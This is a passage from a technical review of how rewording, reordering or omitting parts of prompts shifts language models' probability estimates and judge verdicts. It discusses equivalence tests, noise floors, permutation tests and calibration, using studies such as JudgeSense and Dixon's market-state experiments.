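5. Conclude that the mean shift is inside the margin only if both tests reject their hypotheses at the 5% level.

This gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the mean shift lies entirely between −5 and +5. A study with too little data will have a wide interval and fail the test, so anyone who claims that the wording doesn't matter needs enough data to show it.

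People often use a much weaker criterion, which is that an ordinary significance test found no difference between the wordings. Here a study with too little data is likely to pass. Three invented sets of results show how far the criteria can disagree:

| Shifts, in percentage points | Mean | Standard error | Significantly different from zero? | Mean shown to be within ±5? | Records within ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
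| 100 records: half rise by 10, half fall by 10 | 0 | 1.0 | No | Yes | 0% |
| 9 records: −11, −7, −2, 1, 4, 9, 14, 19, 27 | 6 | 4.1 | No | No | 33% |
| 10,000 records: normally distributed, standard deviation 2 | 0.5 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes | 98% |

In the first row, every record moves by twice the margin, but the rises and falls cancel, so the equivalence test passes easily. That result is correct for the mean but not for individual patients. In the second row, the significance test gives a p-value of about 0.19, which someone might report as "no effect of wording". But the 90% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 13.7, so the data are compatible with an average shift of 13 points. In the last row, the effect of wording is statistically significant but too small to matter much.

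A paper can define robustness properly and still summarize its results using the weaker criterion of finding no significant difference. *GENIE* (2026), a measure of how novel a story is, defines robustness to paraphrase as statistical equivalence, but its introduction reports that no significant difference was detected.

Rejecting the hypothesis that a prompt change has exactly zero effect mainly shows that the study was large enough, because two different prompts almost always produce slightly different distributions. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this makes the hypothesis false in their study before anyone collects data. They also calculated the smallest effect each comparison could reliably detect. The estimated effect was smaller than that in 36 of the 87 comparisons they considered usable, so those estimates are not evidence that the wording had little effect.

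Shifts also cancel out in real data. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) paraphrased questions in five controlled ways, such as replacing words with synonyms or making the style more formal, and measured the accuracy of nine open models on a test of social stereotypes and a test of general knowledge. On the stereotype test, Llama 3 8B's accuracy averaged over all the paraphrases was only 0.12% lower than with the original prompts, but formal style raised it by 1.92% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%. For Gemma 3 12B, switching between active and passive sentences lowered accuracy by 7.34% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation.

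Chataigner and colleagues used a paired t-test to test the average change from each type of paraphrase. They warn that a non-significant result does not mean a model is insensitive to paraphrasing, and attribute such results to changes in opposite directions cancelling out. But a model whose answers hardly changed could also produce a non-significant result, so the t-test can't distinguish between these explanations. Their averages probably also understate the effect of paraphrasing, because they kept the original wording whenever no paraphrase passed their quality checks.

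Rewording a prompt can also change how well a model distinguishes between cases, and comparing only mean scores could miss this. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied the effect of replacing a model that scores research proposals with a newer version. The newer version, Mistral Small 3.2, gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each proposal. Paraphrasing the prompt raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53 but made no difference to the previous version.

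### Margins that come from the data

Zhang and Yang also report a bound that comes from their own results. They tested whether two versions of a model would agree more closely if both received the same background facts. Across 128 proposals, the facts changed the gap between versions by 0.060 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.039 to 0.158). They report that equivalence testing excludes effects of 0.143 standard deviations or more. The 0.143 figure is the upper end of the 90% interval, so it is the smallest margin at which the test would have passed.

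It is a useful way to report a null result, but it shows only that the effect is probably not larger than 0.143. A reader who thinks an effect of 0.10 would matter still doesn't know whether there is one. Almost any dataset passes an equivalence test if the margin is wide enough. The nine patient records in the table would pass with a margin of 14 points, but calling that evidence of stability would be misleading.

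Equivalence tests can also pass too easily if the experimenter treats related cases as independent. Of the 25 models in *JudgeSense*, seven came from one company, and models from the same company may share training data and tendencies. When Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for this, their standard errors grew by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. Standard errors that are too small cause false alarms in an ordinary significance test, but in an equivalence test they can lead the experimenter to conclude that a meaningful change is negligible.

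### The noise floor

Suppose an experimenter estimates a probability by sampling 100 replies, and the model's true frequency of "urgent" is 0.60. If the experimenter samples another 100 replies to the same prompt, the two frequencies will differ by about 5.5 percentage points on average. With a margin of 5 points, more than 40% of such comparisons would wrongly count as a change.

The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs would be about 0.0025 nats, twice the divergence between 50% and 55%. Divergences cannot be negative, so these chance differences do not cancel out. Averaging over 10,000 patients would only estimate the same 0.0025 more precisely. Sampling more replies per prompt would lower the average, to about 0.00025 with 1,000 replies in each run.

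Printed probabilities also have a noise floor. In Jhang's experiment, they differed by 8 to 10 points between repeated runs. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software choose the most probable token each time, can reduce this variation but doesn't always remove it. In *JudgeSense*, 24 of the 25 models ran at temperature zero, but agreement between repeated runs still ranged from 63% to 100%, depending on the model and the task.

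The obvious remedy is to run each prompt more than once and compare the difference between wordings with the difference between repeats. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) turn this idea into a permutation test for written answers. They collect the same number of answers to the original prompt and to the changed one, and convert each answer into an embedding. They then calculate similarity scores among the original answers, which show how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same, and between the original answers and the answers to the changed prompt. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of scores.

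To find out how large this statistic would be by chance, they put all the answers in one pool, split the pool at random into two equal groups, and repeat the calculation. They do this many times. If the prompt change had no effect, the real split should look like any of the random ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random splits with a divergence at least as large) / (1 + number of random splits)

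For example, if 12 out of 999 random splits match or exceed the real divergence, the p-value is 13 / 1,000, or 0.013. The random splits produce positive divergences too, so the comparison already accounts for the noise floor. The method needs no further calls to the model, which are usually the main expense. The random splits have to shuffle the answers rather than the similarity scores, because scores that share an answer are not independent.

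The method can miss a change when a question has two possible answers. Suppose half of the original replies are "urgent" and half are "routine", so two randomly chosen original replies match about half the time. If every reply after the prompt change is "urgent", an original reply will still match a new one half the time. The two sets of similarity scores then look the same, and the test detects no change. An experimenter interested in probabilities can avoid this by keeping the random splits but using the difference in the frequency of "urgent" as the test statistic. Here that difference would be 50 percentage points, and almost no random split would come close.

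Rauba and colleagues also use the observed divergence to measure effect size. This value is positive even for identical prompts, so it would be easier to interpret next to the average divergence from the random splits. They note that failing to reject the null hypothesis means only that the test detected no shift in meaning. The test, like any significance test, cannot by itself show that a shift is within a given margin.

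### When noise hides the effect of wording

*JudgeSense* accounts for noise by comparing reworded prompts with repeated ones. Its benchmark has 880 items in four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses. Each item has two versions of the instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often a model gave the same verdict for both versions, then subtracted how often it did so when they repeated a prompt unchanged. A negative result means that verdicts matched less often after rewording than after repetition.

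The average loss over models was 18.1 percentage points for coherence, 5.7 for truth, 4.5 for preference and 3.4 for relevance. Only the losses for coherence and truth were clearly beyond the two-point threshold after allowing for models from the same company. Much of the coherence loss came from the five-point scale, which gives a verdict more ways to change. Merging the ratings into "high" and "low" reduced the loss to 7.4 points. Nobody independently checked that the instructions in each pair meant the same thing, though readers can inspect all of them.

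Subtracting the noise can be misleading when there is a lot of it. These results are all from the coherence task:

| Model | Agreement across wordings | Agreement on repeats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.668 | 1.000 | −0.332 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of two set-ups | 0.628 | 0.630 | −0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, called directly | 0.792 | 0.998 | −0.206 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, inside an agent program | 0.560 | 0.684 | −0.124 |

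A model can appear insensitive to rewording because its verdicts already vary when the prompt stays the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash appears far less sensitive to wording than Llama 3 8B, yet its verdicts agreed less often across wordings. They changed in 37% of cases even with an identical prompt, which left little room for rewording to make them less consistent. The same effect appeared in Haiku when it ran inside an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. Its verdicts became less consistent in every way, but the estimated loss of consistency from rewording fell from 21 points to 12.

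For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret results where agreement on repeats is below 90%, which excludes 11 of their 98 combinations of model and task. They acknowledge that the rule affects their findings, since the loss on coherence is 18.1 points without those combinations and 15.8 with them.

The mathematics shows what the subtraction measures. If pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities that a model gives verdict k under the two wordings, the expected difference on one item is

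−½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

Suppose a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.51 to 0.49 when a question is reworded. If the software samples its answers, the expected difference is only −0.0004. At temperature zero, the model always answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other, so the difference is −1. Noisy sampling can therefore hide the effect of wording, as Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude, but temperature zero can make a tiny shift in probability look like a complete reversal. It can also hide a large shift, because the answer stays "yes" when the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60. Bellibatlu and colleagues' results are informative for someone who uses a model to give verdicts, but they do not show how far the underlying probabilities moved.

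### An earlier criterion based on betting

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency as the profit a trader could make from it. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance but gives 40% when the question is paraphrased, a trader can treat these probabilities as prices, buy at the lower and sell at the higher, and profit whether or not the event happens.

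With fixed prices, the trader could repeat this without limit. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves the price from a to r earns ln r − ln a if the event happens, and ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − a) if it doesn't. If the two paraphrases have prices p and q and the trader moves both to r, the total profit is

2 ln r − ln p − ln q if the event happens, and

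2 ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q) if it doesn't.

The trader gets the largest guaranteed profit by choosing r so that these two amounts are equal. Solving for r and substituting it back gives

guaranteed profit = −2 ln[√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))]

For prices of 0.7 and 0.4, the square roots are √(0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.529 and √(0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.424, which add up to 0.953. By moving both prices to 0.555, the trader guarantees a profit of −2 × ln 0.953, or about 0.095. If the prices are equal, the square roots add up to 1 and the profit is zero.

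For small differences, this profit is about twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so it also gives more weight to moves near 0% and 100%. Paleka and colleagues counted a pair of forecasts as inconsistent if the profit was at least 0.01. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give roughly that profit, and forecasts of 1% and 4% also reach it. They acknowledge that they had to pick some threshold, and they chose this one to match a forecaster who gives the two main US parties a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election.

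By this standard, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, was inconsistent on 56% of paraphrased pairs based on prediction-market questions and on 53% of pairs based on news articles. GPT-4o, which reasoned before answering, was inconsistent on 37% of pairs in a separate set of questions about events before 2028. Language models wrote and checked the paraphrases, so some pairs may have differed slightly in meaning. Both tested models are now well behind the best available.

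Forecasters that were more consistent across paraphrases also tended to be more accurate on the prediction-market questions, where the correlation between the average profit and the Brier score was 0.57. On the news questions it was only 0.13. Paleka and colleagues then combined each GPT-4o-mini forecast with the forecast for a paraphrase, which made the forecasts more consistent but not reliably more accurate.

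Paleka and colleagues also used a second criterion that explicitly allows for noise. It compares the difference between two forecasts with the random error of an imaginary forecaster who simulates the future 400 times and counts how often the event happens. On this criterion, o1-mini was inconsistent on 61% of the prediction-market pairs and 56% of the news pairs. But they assumed the figure of 400, choosing it to give a threshold similar to that of the betting criterion. They did not estimate how much each model's forecasts varied when it received the same question twice, so an unknown share of these inconsistencies may come from ordinary variation between runs.

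## One experiment with rewrites, reordering and omissions

In a July 2026 preprint, Matthew Dixon tested rewording and omission on the same cases and compared the answers with known probabilities. The cases are short descriptions of financial markets, each in one of three states: favourable ("Bull"), weakening or mixed ("Bear") or severely stressed ("Crisis"). Dixon generated the descriptions from his own probability model, so he could calculate an exact reference posterior for every case. He used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and one he calls GPT-4.0-mini in the preprint. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026), a companion paper with the same main results, lists the second model as the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini.

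### From answer codes to a calibrated probability

Dixon prints one case in full. The prompt gives prior probabilities of 50% for Bull, 30% for Bear and 20% for Crisis. It then lists five findings: strong company earnings, tight credit spreads (risky borrowers pay little more interest than safe ones), normal funding conditions, expanding activity and elevated volatility. It also defines the three states in words and tells the model to choose A for Bull, B for Bear or C for Crisis.

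Dixon turns the model's output into an estimate in four steps:

1. Read the continuation probability of each permitted answer. In this case, GPT-4.1-mini gave A 0.026, B 0.974 and C 0.00001.
2. Add up the probabilities of answers that express the same state. Here each state has only one code, so there is nothing to add.
3. Divide each state's total by m, the probability that all the declared states cover together, and report the remainder separately. The three codes always covered at least 0.9999998, so the division changed almost nothing.
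4. Calibrate the result by applying a formula that Dixon fitted to other cases, using their reference posteriors.

The calibration formula uses log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. With only two states, it would be

calibrated log odds = a + b × raw log odds

Here, a corrects a bias towards one state, and b corrects probabilities that are too extreme or not extreme enough. If a were 3 and b were 0.5, a raw probability of 2.6% would become 77%, and 35% would become 94%. With three states, the formula needs two log ratios, so it has six numbers to fit.

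In the printed case, calibration raised GPT-4.1-mini's probability for Bull from 2.6% to 80.5%, compared with a reference posterior of 94.1%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the reference fell from 0.521 to 0.022 nats.

Dixon asked for the best code rather than a probability, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one code is following his instruction, even though the raw answer looks terrible. The prompt also left out how common each finding is in each state, which anyone would need to calculate 94.1%. Dixon points out that normal funding and elevated volatility both match the prompt's definition of Bear, whereas his probability model weighs all five findings together with the prior.

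A companion case differs only in having easy instead of normal funding. This raises the correct probability of Bull from 94.1% to 99.3%, and GPT-4.1-mini's raw probability rose from 2.6% to 34.9%. These are single runs, but they show that a raw probability can be far too low and still move in the right direction. Calibration depends on such movement because the formula receives only the code probabilities, not the evidence.

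For the main test, Dixon fitted the formula on 240 cases and applied it to 100 others he had set aside, with five runs per case.

| Result on the 100 test cases | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average divergence from the reference posterior, raw | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| Average divergence from the reference posterior, calibrated | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| Most probable state correct, raw | 65.2% | 72.0% |
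| Most probable state correct, calibrated | 80.8% | 79.8% |

Calibration removed more than three quarters of the divergence, but the remaining 0.039 nats is not negligible. On a question with two states, that is the divergence between probabilities of 50% and about 77%.

Dixon also drew a region around each estimate, using another 100 cases to set its size so that it should contain the reference posterior 90% of the time. The regions met this target, containing the posterior in 94 of the 100 test cases for GPT-4.1-mini and 90 for GPT-4o-mini, but they are wide. GPT-4.1-mini's has a radius of 0.137 nats, and on a two-state question a region of that size around 50% would reach up to about 94%.

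More runs of each prompt would hardly have reduced the error. When Dixon measured error on a log-ratio scale, variation between runs of the same prompt accounted for 1.8% of the squared error for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.7% for GPT-4o-mini. The rest remained after averaging the runs. More calibration cases would probably not have helped much either, because most of the improvement came from the first 120.

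The raw probabilities also did not distinguish clear cases from uncertain ones. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, is a standard measure of uncertainty that is zero when one state has all the probability and highest when all states are equally likely. The entropy of the raw probabilities had a correlation of about −0.001 with the entropy of the reference posteriors, compared with 0.742 after calibration. In the two market cases, for example, GPT-4.1-mini gave its code a raw probability near 1 when the correct probability of Bull was 94.1%, and a much lower one when the correct probability was 99.3%.

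### A limit on the effect of rewording

A calibration formula fitted to one wording may fail under another if the new wording changes the model's phrase probabilities. Dixon proves a limit on how much such a change can affect the state probabilities before calibration. Let d be the total variation distance between the phrase distributions under the two wordings, and let m be a probability that the declared states cover under both. After grouping and normalization, the total variation distance between the two state distributions is at most

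2d / m

or 1, if that is smaller.

Grouping cannot increase the distance, because probability that moves between synonyms no longer counts and probability that moves between states counts the same as before. Normalization can increase it, because a state's share is its probability divided by the covered probability, and rewording may change both. In Dixon's proof, each change contributes at most d/m, so together they contribute at most 2d/m.

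Suppose that rewording moves 5 percentage points of phrase probability, so that d is 0.05. The effect depends on how much of the distribution the declared states cover:

| Covered probability m | Urgent, routine and neither, before | Urgent, routine and neither, after | Normalized probability of "urgent" | Dixon's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.10 |
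| 0.2 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.15, 0.05, 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.50 |

The same five-point change moves the estimate five times as far when 80% of the model's answers fit neither state. Someone who saw the normalized numbers without m would think the model had changed its answer by 25 points.

In both rows the actual shift is half of Dixon's limit, and it can never be more than half. Let M be the larger of the two covered probabilities and M′ the smaller. Take any group of states whose total probability, before normalization, is r under the wording with coverage M and r′ under the other. The difference between its normalized probabilities is r/M − r′/M′. Since M′ is no larger than M, r′/M′ is at least r′/M, so the difference is at most (r − r′)/M, which is at most d/M. Total variation is the largest such difference over all groups of states. The limit can therefore be lowered to d/M, without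 the factor of 2.

Dixon derives a similar limit for mistakes in the measurement itself, such as leaving valid phrases out of a group. If these mistakes add up to 0.03, the absolute errors in the state probabilities can sum to 0.075 when m is 0.8 and to 0.30 when m is 0.2. Calibration can then enlarge or shrink these errors, depending on how steep the formula is.

These limits would matter most for free-text answers, where a model can express the same state in many ways or give an answer that fits no state. Dixon's market experiments used fixed codes, so there were no synonyms to group and m was practically 1. The experiments did not test whether grouping makes estimates more stable, or how badly low coverage affects real models. No theorem can guarantee that d will be small for a particular paraphrase, so Dixon had to measure the effect of rewording directly.

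### Paraphrases and the order of the evidence

Dixon used 24 cases, balanced across three levels of entropy in the reference posterior, and changed the prompt for each case in five ways. Two of the changes preserved the information. One reworded the prose, and the other put the evidence before the definitions of the states. The other three each removed either the evidence, the prior or the detailed definitions. Dixon ran each version of each case twice, which gave 48 measurements per version for each model.

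He counted an information-preserving rewrite as equivalent to the original if the Jensen–Shannon divergence stayed within a margin he had fixed in advance. The counts in this table follow from the percentages he reports.

| Rewrite | GPT-4.1-mini within margin | GPT-4o-mini within margin |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prose | 45 of 48 (93.8%) | 48 of 48 (100%) |
| Evidence before definitions | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 39 of 48 (81.3%) |

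Dixon concludes that the estimates were mostly stable under paraphrase but depended on the order of the prompt. He recommends keeping the order fixed across prompts that share a calibration formula.

Dixon does not state the size of the margin alongside these rates, and their meaning depends heavily on it. In a related experiment with two equivalent prompts, he set a limit of 0.02 nats for the average divergence and 0.10 for the largest. On a two-state question, a margin of 0.02 would allow a move from 50% to just under 70%, and a margin of 0.10 would allow one to almost 90%. If the margin here was in that range, some of the rewrites that passed could have changed a decision. A much smaller margin would make 93.8% an impressive result and the failures after reordering less worrying.

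Comparing the two rewrites is more informative, because both had to meet the same margin on the same cases. Reordering did worse with both models. But the 48 measurements come from only 24 independent cases, so a pass rate of 70.8% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 85%, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true pass rate of 86%.

The published totals for GPT-4o-mini allow a rough test of whether reordering really was worse than paraphrasing. Reordering failed nine times and the paraphrase never failed. Each case had two runs, so the nine failures came from between five and nine cases. If the two rewrites were equally likely to cause a failure, each of these cases would have been as likely to fail only under the paraphrase as only under reordering. The probability that all of them would fail under the same rewrite is 0.06 for five cases and 0.004 for nine. This is fairly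 good evidence of a difference, although its strength depends on how the failures were distributed across cases.

That calculation can't be done for GPT-4.1-mini from the same totals, because its three paraphrase failures may have come from cases that also failed after reordering. Its results point in the same direction, but both models come from one company and were tested on the same 24 cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate experiments would be.

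Some failures may also be due to variation between runs. Dixon used deterministic settings, but the totals of 45 and 39 are odd, so for each model at least one case must have passed in one run and failed in the other. A pass rate for repeats of the original prompt would show how often cases fail from this variation alone. Run-to-run variation was a small share of the total error in the main test, but that total was large enough that the variation could still push some cases over a tight margin.

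Dixon did not test why order matters. It may matter because these models process a prompt from left to right. The definitions can then affect how a model interprets "elevated volatility" as it processes the evidence only if they come first. Another possibility is that text near the end of a prompt has more influence on the next token. Putting the definitions both before and after the evidence might help to separate these explanations.

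The paraphrase result is also narrow, because the experiment tested only one kind of rewording, on a short, regular prompt containing five standard findings. How stable the models appear overall depends on which rewrites the experimenter includes. If reordering counts as rewording, GPT-4.1-mini passed 79 of 96 comparisons (82%) and GPT-4o-mini passed 87 (91%).

### Deleting the evidence, the prior or the definitions

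Deleting the evidence increased the average divergence from the reference posterior by 0.173 nats for GPT-4.1-mini (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.244) and by 0.200 for GPT-4o-mini (0.133 to 0.268). These increases are large compared with the average errors of 0.039 and 0.037 in the main test, so the stability results cannot be explained by estimates that never moved.

These results do not show that the models responded correctly to the loss of evidence, because Dixon compared the new estimates with the posterior for the complete case. In the case with normal funding, that posterior gives Bull 94.1%. With all five findings removed, the correct answer would be the prior of 50%, 30% and 20%, which is 0.148 nats from that posterior. A perfect forecaster would therefore appear to get worse by 0.148 nats on this case, and a model that jumped to an unjustified conclusion could show a similar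 increase. Comparing the estimates with the prior would distinguish the two.

Deleting the prior had no clear effect on the average error, and neither did deleting the detailed definitions. The evidence in these cases can be strong enough to make the prior almost irrelevant, so this result doesn't show that the models ignored the prior. In the normal-funding case, someone who didn't know the prior and treated the three states as equally likely would give Bull about 91% instead of 94%, a divergence of only 0.002 nats. A test with 24 cases could easily miss effects of that size. Cases with weak evidence and very unequal priors would better test whether a model uses the prior.

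The definitions may have had little effect because the findings are easy to interpret without them. A model trained on a lot of financial news should already associate strong earnings and easy funding with a favourable market. The result might differ in a field where the states have unfamiliar or disputed definitions.

The omissions are also hard to compare with the rewrites because Dixon summarizes them differently. He reports the share of estimates that stayed within a margin for rewrites, and the average increase in error for omissions. Average divergences for all five changes would show, for example, whether moving the evidence has a tenth or half the effect of deleting it.

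### Adding an irrelevant or contradictory sentence

Another test, with 12 cases per model, does use a common scale. Dixon added either an irrelevant administrative sentence or a piece of evidence that contradicted the rest, and measured the change in both the raw code probabilities and the calibrated estimates.

| Measure | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation after irrelevant sentence, raw | 0.047 | 0.072 |
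| Total variation after contradiction, raw | 0.174 | 0.258 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence after irrelevant sentence, calibrated | 0.0168 | 0.0084 |
| Moved in the correct direction after contradiction | 95.8% | 100% |

Both models clearly responded more to contradictory evidence, which moved the raw probabilities about 3.6 times as far as the irrelevant sentence did. But the irrelevant sentence still had more than a quarter of the effect. Dixon calls the movement modest and notes wide uncertainty. On a two-state question, a divergence of 0.0168 nats corresponds to a move from 50% to 68%, and 0.0084 nats to a move from 50% to about 63%. Many users would consider such changes important if an administrative note had caused them.

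The table also shows that calibration can change which model appears more stable. GPT-4o-mini's raw probabilities moved further than GPT-4.1-mini's after the irrelevant sentence was added, but its calibrated estimates moved less. The two measures of distance weight changes differently, so calibration may not explain the whole reversal.

After a contradiction, the calibrated estimates moved in the right direction in 23 of 24 measurements (95.8%). Dixon again ran each of the 12 cases twice. He also calculated the cosine of the angle between the actual and correct movements, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The averages were 0.838 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.913 for GPT-4o-mini. A cosine does not depend on the length of a movement, so these scores would be the same if the estimates had moved a tenth of the correct distance or double it. They are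 good evidence that the estimates responded to new information, but not that they responded by the right amount.

### Comparison with printed probabilities

Dixon also tested whether reading continuation probabilities is worth the extra effort compared with asking the model for a number. He obtained both kinds of probability from the same model for 200 professional-style market texts, compiled from Federal Reserve economic and financial data. The possible answers were four readings of the text, including that it contained insufficient information.

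The most probable answer was correct for 177 of the 200 texts (88.5%) when Dixon used continuation probabilities and for 163 (81.5%) when he used printed ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.1 to 12.6 percentage points, after accounting for the texts coming from only 60 groups of related cases.

Continuation probabilities also had a better Brier score and a better log loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer. The log loss was lower by 0.788, which is equivalent to giving the correct answer about 2.2 times as much probability in every case. The improvement may have been uneven, though. Log loss heavily penalizes a probability close to zero for the correct answer, so a few printed zeros could account for a large part of the difference.

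An answer counted as correct if it matched a label that Dixon's protocol had assigned from the text and that someone had checked by hand against fixed definitions. The labels did not depend on later market movements, so the comparison tests how well each method interprets a text, not how well it forecasts. A different set of definitions might favour the other method. Kim and Kang found that token scores depend strongly on the text before the answer, which is another reason not to generalize from one prompt design.

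The comparison also does not show which method is more stable. Dixon tested rewrites and omissions only on the probabilities of answer codes, not on printed probabilities, which could be less accurate but more stable.

### A separate formula for each prompt

If a change in the prompt has a consistent effect, an experimenter may be able to correct for it. Dixon tried this in a separate experiment with three market states and two prompts containing the same evidence. The raw probabilities under the two prompts differed by only 0.009 nats on average, which alone would have made the prompts look equivalent, but the largest difference was 0.134 nats, above the limit of 0.10 that he had set beforehand. On a two-state question, 0.134 nats is the divergence between probabilities of 50% and about 94%.

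He then fitted a separate calibration formula for each prompt on one set of cases and tested the formulas on others. The average difference fell to 0.001 nats and the largest to 0.011, which is about the divergence between probabilities of 50% and 64%. Most of the disagreement between these prompts was therefore systematic, and calibration removed it.

Dixon also checked accuracy by giving the model eight pieces of evidence in succession and using its calibrated output to update a running estimate after each one. In 28 of 30 new sequences, the estimate stayed within a total variation distance of 0.19 from the reference posterior at every step. That still allows errors of up to 19 percentage points. The experiment also used only six different pieces of evidence, so it tested the formulas on far less variety than ordinary text contains.

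This method could help a hospital or a bank that uses a few fixed templates. It needs a set of cases with known posteriors for each template, and it must be repeated when the provider updates the model. It can't help a user who words the question in a new way, because nobody has fitted a formula for that wording. It might reduce the effect of putting the evidence first in the 24-case experiment, but only if the shift is similar from case to case.

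Dixon leaves to future work replication with other models, other kinds of rewording and later versions of the same services. His companion paper reports the same 520 market cases, so it is not a replication. Newer models could behave differently, particularly those that reason before they answer. The models Dixon tested had to reply with a single token, so they could not write out the five findings in a standard order or compare them with the definitions before choosing a code.

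## How far rewording moves probabilities in other experiments

A prompt that asks for a probability describes a case and then makes a request, as in "The patient has a high fever, at 39.8 °C. What is the probability that she is urgent?" Rewording the case can accidentally change the evidence, for example by dropping a hedge. Rewording the request doesn't change the evidence, but it can change how the model uses the evidence or what its number means. A hospital can use the same request every time, but it can't make all its doctors describe a fever in the same words.

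Dixon's pass rates of 94% and 100% for reworded prose do not separate these two effects. Other experiments changed only one part at a time.

### Rewording the case

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested rewording on complaints that US consumers had made about financial companies. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, with instructions to preserve every fact. The styles imitated writers who differed in age, education, social class and whether they lived in a city, suburb or rural area. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy such as correcting a record, and money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini returned only their choice. The third system, a commercial model called Jev, gave a probability for each option, so only its results show how far rewording moved probabilities.

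This table gives the average total variation distance between two of Jev's answers about the same complaint.

| What changed | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same text scored twice) | 0.021 |
| Order of the three remedies reversed | 0.058 |
| Paraphrase by the other model, same style | 0.091 |
| Paraphrase by the other model, different style | 0.092 |

Paraphrasing the prompt changed probability estimates by about 9 percentage points on average, more than four times the noise floor. Writing the paraphrase in the style of a different type of writer added almost nothing to that change.

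Priest also broke down the variation in Jev's probability of a monetary remedy by source. About 47% came from which model wrote the paraphrase, because all 36 of one model's versions of a complaint tended to shift together. Another 39% came mostly from the wording of individual versions, and 12% from option order and noise. Only 1.6% came from effects of the writer's style that appeared in both models' paraphrases. An experiment that uses a single model to write every paraphrase would therefore miss about half of this variation.

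Some of the movement may be a correct response to changed facts. Priest had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 compare a sample of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites with the original complaints. Claude found a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, but they agreed little beyond chance on which ones (Cohen's kappa of 0.16). Leaving out the rewrites that either model flagged reduced the share of pairs with different decisions about money only slightly, from 5.0% to 4.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 3.3% to 3.0% for Jev. The check covered only 40 complaints and none of GPT-5-mini's rewrites, so it can't show whether factual differences between the two writers' rewrites explain the 47%.

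Across all 1,000 complaints, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 3.8% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% for GPT-5-mini. These rates are low partly because the models seldom awarded money. GPT-4o-mini did so 8.6% of the time. Awarding money at random at that rate would produce different decisions in 2 × 0.086 × 0.914, or 15.7%, of pairs, about four times GPT-4o-mini's actual rate. For 85% of complaints, GPT-4o-mini made the same decision about money in all 36 styles, so all of its inconsistency came from the other 15%.

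To check that the systems responded to facts, Priest had GPT-4o-mini edit the facts of 200 complaints without changing the style. One edit added a documented error by the bank that had cost the customer a specific amount. Another made the problem the customer's own fault or a result of terms the customer had accepted. With the three remedies scored 0, 1 and 2, scores for the two versions differed by an average of 1.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.06 for Jev.

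Priest reports that facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect as style, depending on the system. This ratio compares the effect of editing facts with the largest average gap between groups of writers, such as college and high-school graduates. That gap is much smaller than the typical effect of rewording one complaint, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average. In the first 500 complaints, the average absolute difference in outcome between two of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of the same complaint was 0.147 when GPT-4o-mini decided and 0.084 when Jev did. By this measure, facts mattered about 11 times as much as wording for GPT-4o-mini and 13 times as much for Jev.

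Even those ratios depend on which facts the edits changed. These edits reversed who was at fault. Changing a less important fact, such as whether the customer had phoned the bank once or twice, might move the probability no more than a paraphrase does.

### Rewording only the question

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) kept the case fixed and changed only how the question began: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" or "Estimate the probability that". The experiment mainly tested whether models' probabilities agree with one another, and the three wordings helped distinguish unstable answers from inconsistent ones.

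The test uses the law of total probability. In the made-up clinic, 20% of patients have a high fever. The probability of being urgent is 0.60 with a fever and 0.10 without one, so the overall probability must be

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.20.

If a model gives these four numbers but puts the overall probability at 0.30, its estimates are inconsistent, whatever the truth about the clinic. A trader could profit from the inconsistency much as they could from two different prices for the same event.

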